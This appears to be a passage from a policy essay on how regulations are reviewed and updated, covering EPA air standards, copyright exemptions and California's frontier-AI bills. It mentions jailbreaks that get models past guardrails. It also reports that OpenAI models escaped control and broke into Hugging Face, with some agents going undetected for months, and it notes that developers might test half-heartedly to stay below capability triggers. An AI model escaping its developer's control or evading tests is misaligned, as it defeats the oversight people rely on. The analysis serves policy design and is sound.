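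Administrations have also replaced the advisers. EPA disbanded the committee's specialist panel on particles in 2018, during Trump's first term. Biden's EPA dismissed the whole committee in 2021, and Trump's EPA dismissed the new committee in January 2025. An advisory committee is less independent if each new president can replace its members.

The particle limit has changed or been challenged with every recent change of government. EPA kept it at 12 in December 2020. Under Biden, it added newer studies to its 2019 scientific assessment instead of writing a full new one, and on that basis cut the limit to 9 in 2024. Industry groups and several states sued. After Trump returned to office, EPA at first planned to replace the limit through a new regulation, but in November 2025 it instead asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the limit down. In the motion, quoted in Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air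 Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur*, EPA "confesses error" and argues that it acted unlawfully in 2024 by changing the limit without a thorough review.

The court unanimously refused EPA's request on 26 June 2026. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explains that the court read the act as requiring a thorough review every five years, but not for changes made between those reviews. For those changes, EPA may limit itself to the most relevant science, as long as it gives good reasons and protects health. Vargas sees EPA's request as an attempt to avoid public rulemaking. If the request had succeeded, EPA would have removed the limit without a proposal or public comments, and the legal ground for removing it would have slowed future updates.

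The ruling also helps officials who want weaker limits. A lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA can now reconsider the same standard without a thorough review. The agency would still have to show that a looser limit protects health, and that requirement is the act's main safeguard against a quick reversal.

Winning the case did not put the new limit into practice. EPA had until February 2026 to identify the areas that violate it, a step that requires states to write clean-up plans, but missed that deadline too. In July a federal court in California ordered EPA to identify the areas by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). On ozone, EPA began a new review in 2023 but had not finished it by the five-year deadline in December 2025, so the limit stays at 0.070.

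### Exemptions that expire every three years

Section 1201 of American copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998, bans people from bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban can apply even when their purpose is legal, such as repairing a tractor that runs on locked software. Congress therefore let the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) describes the arrangement as a "fail-safe".

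People who want an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not obstruct lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Copyright Office takes petitions and three rounds of written comments, holds hearings and consults an agency in the Commerce Department. The cycle that ended in October 2024 took almost 17 months, nearly half of the three-year period.

At first, supporters had to argue for every exemption from scratch at each review. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress declined to renew an exemption for people who unlocked newly bought phones to use them on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition in protest, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

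The Office introduced a simpler renewal procedure for the cycle that began in 2017. Someone who relies on an exemption now files a short petition explaining why people still need it, and the Register recommends renewal unless an opponent gives a substantial reason to reconsider. In October 2017 the Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption, according to RightsTech's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2017). In the current cycle, the Office received 43 renewal petitions and plans to renew every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew enough opposition that its supporters must argue for it again by October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

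Even the simpler procedure requires someone to file a petition. One exemption let people with disabilities bypass a lock on a video game to use a different controller. In 2021 the Register thought the case for it was strong enough to urge Congress to make it permanent. Nobody asked to renew it in 2023, and it expired the next year, although nobody had determined that players no longer needed it.

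Missed reviews therefore hurt different people under the two laws. An outdated pollution limit stays in place if EPA does nothing, which hurts people who breathe the polluted air. People who want to use a locked product lose a right they had if nobody petitions the Copyright Office.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Security and academic groups then proposed a broader one for "trustworthiness" research, which tests whether AI systems produce biased, harmful or copyright-infringing material. They argued that this research often required getting around a company's safeguards and that fear of legal trouble was discouraging researchers. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office consults, supported an exemption.

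The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that the research mattered and that it probably did not infringe copyright. But in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) she recommended refusing the exemption, because the evidence did not show that the ban on breaking locks was what stood in the researchers' way. She considered three kinds of obstacle:

- **Accounts.** A company may ban a researcher, who then opens another account. Most federal trial courts have held that using a valid password is not breaking a lock, even if the user has no permission.
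- **Rate limits.** Companies cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers mostly deal with this by spacing out their requests, which is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- **Guardrails.** Companies train models and add filters to prevent harmful answers. A "jailbreak" prompt tricks the model into answering anyway, but the system processes it in the same way as any other prompt.

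An exemption also would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Perlmutter concluded that the main obstacle was the companies' control over their online services, which copyright law does not regulate.

In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed her reasons because they imply that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. This helps researchers but protects them less than an exemption would, because a court could disagree with her.

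Perlmutter's reasoning seems right for the services she examined. The refusal shows that a review can work properly and still leave the problem unsolved. The Librarian called the process "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues" raised by new technology and urged Congress to consider them. California's yearly review of SB 53 has a similar limit, because it does not cover the definition of an incident.

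### How rare planned revision is

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often American regulators plan to learn from experience and revise their rules. They collected 32 reported federal initiatives by searching earlier records and asking lawyers and officials for examples. Of these, 19 belonged to health, safety or environmental agencies, four belonged to other agencies, and nine applied across the government.

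They counted an initiative as "planned adaptation" if it had a prior commitment to re-examine a policy and a systematic effort to produce new evidence for doing so. Only five of the 32 qualified:

- the air quality standards
- aviation safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes
- the monitoring of medicines already on sale
- recommended levels of nutrients for people
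- the equivalent levels for farm animals and pets

More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier check, either because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they involved only minor changes. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence but did not change their rules. The highway safety agency, for example, had published a series of studies on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to revise a rule.

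The figure of five out of 32 comes from an informal sample that included only programmes somebody had reported as involving review, so it isn't an estimate for American regulation as a whole. The true share is probably lower, since rules with no plan for revision had no reason to be reported.

IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) records a 2016 meeting that discussed self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Jonathan Wiener, who helped organise the meeting, later wrote *Adaptive Regulation* (2019) with Lori Bennear, a fellow professor at Duke University. The paper distinguishes rules that change only when officials decide to revise them from rules that adjust automatically, by a formula set in advance, as new data arrive.

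An automatic rule avoids late reviews and lawsuits about deadlines, but legislators have to know beforehand what to measure. For example, a formula could have tightened EPA's old limit on dust every few years, but it would not have shown that EPA should be measuring much smaller particles.

### What makes a review lead to change

The table compares four of these cases on the conditions that seem to matter most.

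| | What prevents delay? | Who produces the evidence? | Must officials decide? | Who pays for the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Anyone can sue over a missed deadline | EPA scientists, checked by an outside committee | Yes | Congress, generously for particles |
| Copyright exemptions | They expire | Mostly the petitioners | Yes | Mostly the petitioners |
| Air crashes | Each crash starts an investigation | The NTSB, separate from the regulator since 1975 | They must answer each recommendation | Congress |
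| Human nutrition | Nothing | A panel of university scientists | No | Whichever agencies agree to sponsor a review |

Enforceable deadlines have probably made the most difference to air quality, since EPA finished most of its reviews only after a court set a deadline. But a court can enforce a deadline only if the law requires a specific action by that date. Under the EU's AI Act, a report proposing no change satisfies the yearly review duty. By contrast, EPA must issue a formal decision with reasons even when it keeps a standard, and its opponents can challenge those reasons.

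McCray and colleagues found that in all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. In aviation, Congress moved the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Department of Transportation after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. By 2010 the NTSB, which also studies near misses, had made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted over 80% of them.

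The Copyright Office may become less independent. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 that would end the Library's supervision of the Office and let the president appoint the Register. The exemptions could then start to change with the president, as the advice on air quality already has.

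Funding matters because a scheduled review is of little use without new evidence. Scientists used to update the nutrition standards about every five years. After the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995, updates happened only when enough sponsors agreed to pay for one. A scheduled review can also attract research money, because funders know that officials will soon need the results. The Institute of Medicine applied this idea to medicines in 2006, when it proposed that regulators review all the evidence on a new drug after five years and that manufacturers help pay for the studies.

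### The case against required reviews

Reviews take staff and money away from other work. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Perlmutter (2026) told the Senate that reviewing exemptions every three years was one of several major continuing tasks that Congress had added to her Office's work. Most of the exemptions she reviews are uncontroversial. The simplified renewals are a sensible response because they let the Office concentrate on disputed cases.

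Companies also need to know that a rule will last before they spend money complying with it. An agency that keeps reopening its rules can look weak or vulnerable to political pressure. Neither industry nor campaigners have pushed hard for regular reviews, although both often complain about existing rules. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear companies would outspend them each time a rule came up for review.

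The most serious objection to enforceable deadlines is that they let litigants choose what an agency works on. When a court orders EPA to finish its ozone review, the agency may have to take staff and money from a more urgent problem that has no organised group behind it. The American Lung Association had the lawyers to sue repeatedly over ozone and soot, but the lead review was delayed until a local group in Missouri sued, even though lead damages children's brains.

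But EPA also left the old lead limit in place for most of those thirty years, when nobody sued and it was free to set its own priorities. A better answer may be a longer interval that courts still enforce. McCray and colleagues think five years may be shorter than air quality science requires, and EPA's reviews still produced large changes at an actual average interval of just over eight years. An agency with a realistic deadline would have less excuse for missing it, and litigants would have fewer chances to set its timetable.

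## Design choices for frontier AI rules, compared

A deadline that courts enforce helps when officials leave an outdated rule alone, but not when they change a rule too freely, which is also common. The table compares ten of the cases so far.

| Rule | What changed | Who changed it | What set it off | How long it took | Default outcome | How people could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
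| California's SB 53 | Nothing yet, but a bill would widen the definition of an incident | The Legislature, if it acts | The escapes of July 2026 | Over four months so far | The old definitions stay | Hearings and votes in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start 16 months later | Parliament and the Council | Late standards and industry pressure | Eight months from proposal to law | The duties start in August 2026 | Votes in both institutions |
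| Colorado's AI Act | Notices and explanations replaced the duty of care | The state legislature | The governor's doubts, then a lawsuit and federal pressure | Two years | The first law takes effect | Hearings, votes and a lawsuit |
| Biden's AI order | The reporting duty ended | President Trump | A change of president | One day | The order stays | The next election |
| Chip export rule | The H800 needed a licence | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Nvidia designed a chip around the limit | 13 months | The old limit stays | Comments afterwards, with little court review |
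| Broadband label | Three reversals | The FCC, until a court stopped it | New majorities on the FCC | Two to 13 years between reversals | The current label stays | Public comments and lawsuits |
| Supply-chain statutes | They reached an American company over contract terms | The Defense Department | A failed negotiation | One week from ultimatum to designation | The company stays eligible | Lawsuits afterwards |
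| Section 215 | "Relevant" came to cover most Americans' phone records, until Congress ended bulk collection | A secret court, then Congress | A government request, then a leak and an end date | Nine years | The power expires | Hardly at all before the leak |
| Lead limit | A tenfold cut | The EPA | A lawsuit over missed reviews | 30 years | The old limit stays | Public comments and lawsuits |
| Video game exemption | It ended | Nobody | Nobody filed a petition | Three years | The exemption expires | A new petition in the next cycle |

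A set date contributed to only three of these outcomes, in the cases of phone records, lead and video games. The lead review also required a lawsuit, and the reform of phone records collection under Section 215 also required a leak. Most of the other changes followed an incident, a workaround or a change of government, which do not follow a review schedule.

The two fastest changes, Trump's revocation and the Pentagon's designation, gave outsiders no chance to object beforehand. Slower changes were not always open either. The phone records programme, for example, ran in secret for seven years. The H800 case shows that a change can be slow even when it is exempt from procedural requirements.

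In six of the ten cases, inaction would have left things as they were. In the EU and Colorado, inaction would have brought new duties into force, so companies had a strong reason to bargain.

### A stated purpose and a capable updater

Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, think updating may be the most important part of an AI policy. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles to it: companies fear unexpected changes, legislators fear that an agency will interpret the law too broadly, and a state agency may not know enough to update the rules.

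To address the second worry, they propose a purpose clause, which states in the law what updates are for. One sample clause would limit updates to covering "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or models that substantially increase a named harm. Another would direct the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no risk.

The "or" in the first sample leaves open whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Legislators who want to cover both groups of models should write two thresholds with separate duties.

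A clear purpose clause would have helped most with the supply-chain statutes. If Congress had written that they protect against covert tampering, the appeals court could hardly have relied on a dictionary definition to apply them to a supplier that openly refused a contract term. A purpose clause would also have given the auditors of the supercomputer controls a standard for judging each new threshold. It would have helped little with Section 215, where the government made its argument in secret. The main drawback is litigation, because every important word in the clause gives someone a reason to sue.

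Weil and colleagues want the law to name a competent body to update the rules, give it data and experts, and let it act between scheduled reviews. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53. A body that updates the rules would also need the power to demand training records, because outsiders' estimates of compute have been poor.

A body that relies on companies for information when it updates rules may come to share their views. The US government raised its supercomputer threshold in 2002 partly because of an industry forecast that proved wrong. The best protection is to have a separate body check the evidence, as in aviation, and to publish the data behind each change. Neither measure helps much if a new administration can replace the people who check the evidence, as happened with the EPA's advisers.

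### Evidence first, detailed rules later

Some proposals would have companies report their practices before the government sets standards for those practices. SB 53 mostly works this way, as does the federal Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct CAISI, the government's testing centre, to track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review.

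A reporting stage would have helped Colorado, whose legislators replaced their first law without seeing any impact assessments. Biden's reporting duty might also have been harder to revoke if the government had published something useful from the reports by January 2025.

But a reporting duty can collect the wrong evidence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) introduces AB 1, her bill to strengthen SB 53, and notes that much of what people know about the recent incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. According to Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they reached outside networks. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI in November over its security during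 testing. A count of such incidents would have helped legislators decide in 2025 what to require next.

The approach also suits anyone who wants to put off regulation indefinitely, because there is always more to learn. A law can limit the delay by setting a deadline for an agency to either propose rules or explain publicly why it thinks none are necessary.

AB 1 would introduce both stages at once. It would widen the range of incidents that developers must report and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are in immediate danger. It would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

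### Duties that start on a condition

Legislators can also pass a strict rule now that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany borrows the decision tree from machine learning. If AI destroyed many jobs, extra unemployment benefits would begin automatically, while job growth would lead to different policies. For AI models themselves, he prefers triggers, such as a ban that starts when models reach a chosen benchmark, and sliding scales, which tighten the rules as models improve.

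AI companies have already voluntarily promised to apply certain safeguards when their models reach certain capabilities. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every laboratory, carry no penalties and leave companies to decide what is safe enough.

Skladany also argues that such laws would give laboratories more certainty, contrary to the common complaint that adaptable rules discourage investment. That is true if the triggering condition depends on a company's own model. A developer that knows a certain hacking ability will trigger containment duties can budget for them before training starts. A condition such as national unemployment is much harder to plan around. No trigger protects a company from legislators, who he says could amend an adaptive law at any time.

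A conditional start would have suited the EU's high-risk duties. If the original Act had made them apply once technical standards were available, with a latest possible date, companies would not have had to wait until six days before the deadline to learn that the duties were postponed. Parliament and the Council rejected such a trigger in 2026, partly because it made the start date less certain.

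The danger is that whoever measures the condition can control whether the duties apply. A developer could stay below a capability trigger by testing its model half-heartedly, or by designing it to fall just short, as Nvidia apparently did with the H20 chip. An outside tester would make half-hearted testing harder. Officials could also delay the duties forever by never finding that the condition has been met, which a latest start date would prevent.

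### Updating within limits

SB 53 lost its updating power in 2025 after business groups complained of "unfettered authority". Legislators could have kept the power but limited it by setting the highest and lowest permitted thresholds, capping how far the threshold could move in a year, and requiring notice, public comment and reasons for each change.

Having the legislature set a range and the agency choose a number within it is also the best answer to the objection that delegation takes decisions away from elected officials. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can also veto the choice. Congress can't have the same veto, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can overrule an agency only through a measure that goes to the president. But it can delay each change long enough to pass one. Because courts now defer less to agencies' interpretations of statutes, an express power to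 choose the number is also safer than an undefined term that the agency would have to interpret.

The limits on an agency's power to adjust a threshold have to fit the pace of the technology. Suppose the threshold is meant to track a fixed capability and algorithms improve sixfold a year. If the agency may cut the threshold only threefold a year, after two years it will have cut it by a factor of 9 when it needed 36, leaving the threshold four times too high. If the agency could keep up with the sixfold improvement, a permitted range from 10^25 down to 10^23 would last about two and a half years. The legislature would then have to vote again, which seems about right for a decision of this size.

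Limits also help companies plan. With them, a developer can know the lowest threshold it could face next year and how much warning it will get, even if it can't know the threshold itself. Data centre operators had only three days' notice of the rule on renting chips.

An agency that can update a threshold may still move it in only one direction. The supercomputer thresholds only rose, because of pressure from exporters, and the pollution limits mostly fell, because of a statute about health. The updating procedure itself caused neither trend. Legislators can make a one-way drift easier to notice by requiring the agency to report each year on which models the rule covered needlessly and which dangerous ones it missed. They should also require equally good evidence for raising a threshold and for lowering it.

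A new administration can still reverse the last one's decisions within the range, as the FCC did with broadband. A narrower range makes each reversal smaller, but all the permitted numbers will become inaccurate sooner.

### Independent verifiers and SB 813

California has also tried moving some of the updating outside government. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. The tests can therefore improve without a new law or regulation.

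An earlier draft left more of this work to public bodies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice, and reviewed them at least once a year. The enacted law has no commission, and the agency need only review its criteria "regularly". The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

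SB 813 would not have required anyone to look at OpenAI's tests in July 2026, because it doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. It could become more useful if another law made audits compulsory, since the state would already have a way to recognise competent auditors. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, dozens of countries want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

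One of those pitfalls is that developers pay the verifiers. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and requires verifiers to be free of the developer's control. But a developer can still choose the verifier it expects to be most lenient and drop one that was too critical. The law does limit the value of a lenient audit, because an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm.

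AB 1 deals with this better by having the state assign "embedded" evaluators, who would be based inside the largest developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also recommends embedded evaluators, and Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with some who have access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might notice an escape that the company had missed or chosen not to disclose. They may also come to identify with the company, so the state should rotate them. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a company's risk report and judge whether its redactions were justified.

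Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because California was building its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where feasible. OpenAI supported both bills.

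### The quarterly compute cap

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) would delegate far more. Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and it is still a proposal. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act is meant to slow AI systems' recursive self-improvement. The largest developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing that goes into self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, but it would first have to make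 formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

A percentage cap can drift as badly as a fixed threshold. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on computing, about what Anthropic spends, and a 25% cap lets it put $2.5 billion of that into self-improvement. If its spending grows fourfold in a year, the same cap allows $10 billion. To hold the amount steady, the office would have to cut the percentage by about 29% every quarter, before allowing for better algorithms. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill could also lead to absolute limits on capability. These would avoid the problem but be harder to measure.

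Quarterly decisions would prevent the kind of delay that left the chip rental gap open for 49 months. But they would also give companies four chances a year to lobby, and the office would have only three new monthly reports to consider each time. Data centres take years to plan, so investors could fairly object to a limit that could change every three months. It would be better to collect the figures monthly and revise the caps once a year, with an emergency power for anything urgent and outer limits set in the statute.

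Mowshowitz endorses the bill, although a year earlier he would have been too worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively to do so. He now thinks AI is moving too fast to avoid that risk. That supports letting someone act quickly, but it doesn't show that an emergency office can judge how much AI research is safe. The office would need technical staff before it could use the power well.

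### A scope clause, tested on 2025 and 2026

The following clause combines several of these ideas. It takes its threshold, size test and 24-hour deadline from AB 1.

1. The purpose of this law is to control models that could help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack, or that could escape their developer's control. A dangerous model stays covered even after better ones appear.
2. The law applies to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. They must notify the state before training any model with more than 10^25 operations, and test it for these dangers.
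3. They must report any loss of control over any of their models within 24 hours of discovering it, even if it injures nobody.
4. A state AI safety office may set the threshold anywhere between 10^23 and 10^26, and may add types of incident that fit the purpose. It may demand training records, and it must take comments and publish its reasons.
5. The office must decide by 1 January each year whether to change anything, and again within 60 days of a serious incident. Changes take effect after 90 days, so that the Legislature has time to pass a law against them.
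6. If the office misses the yearly deadline, the threshold falls to a third of its current level, but never below 10^23. Anyone may ask a court to order a decision.

Suppose California had put this into force on 1 January 2025.

| Date | Event | SB 53 as enacted | The clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump ends the federal reporting duty | Not yet law | Large developers notify California of new models above 10^25 |
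| January 2026 | The first update is due | Takes effect at 10^26, with no review due for a year | The office decides, or the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| During 2026 | Anthropic advances the frontier with some models below 10^26 | Leaves those models out | Covers those above the threshold in force |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No report due | Report due within 24 hours of discovery |
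| By late September 2026 | Governments are still working out a response | No extra review | The office must decide whether to change anything |

The clause would have helped most in 2025, when California would have received notices even after the federal reporting duty ended. In 2026 it would probably have covered the Claude models that advanced the frontier, though Anthropic has disclosed only that they took fewer than 10^26 operations.

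The clause would have added little for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI announced the break-in anyway. It would have mattered more for the other incidents, which the state could have started counting as companies discovered them. But some agents went undetected for months, and companies couldn't have reported them during that time. Catching such agents would take evaluators inside the company or a duty to monitor models.

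The default in the sixth part is the most debatable choice. Under SB 53, developers lose nothing when a review is missed. Under this default, a missed review would bring more of their models under the law, so the companies with the most lobbyists would want the office to decide on time. But officials who wanted a lower threshold could get one by doing nothing, without giving reasons. Letting developers sue for a decision reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

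The size test could also go out of date. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million in revenue (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and the enacted law sets it at $500 million. The office should be able to raise the clause's spending figure as budgets grow, though a small company with a dangerous model would still not be covered.

A clause written in December 2026 can easily cover the incidents of July, but legislators in 2025 could not have known what would go wrong. The review after a serious incident therefore matters more than any of the numbers. Those legislators probably would not have passed this clause, since they had just removed a milder updating power from SB 53. The politics have since changed, and the speaker of the Assembly is now a co-author of AB 1.
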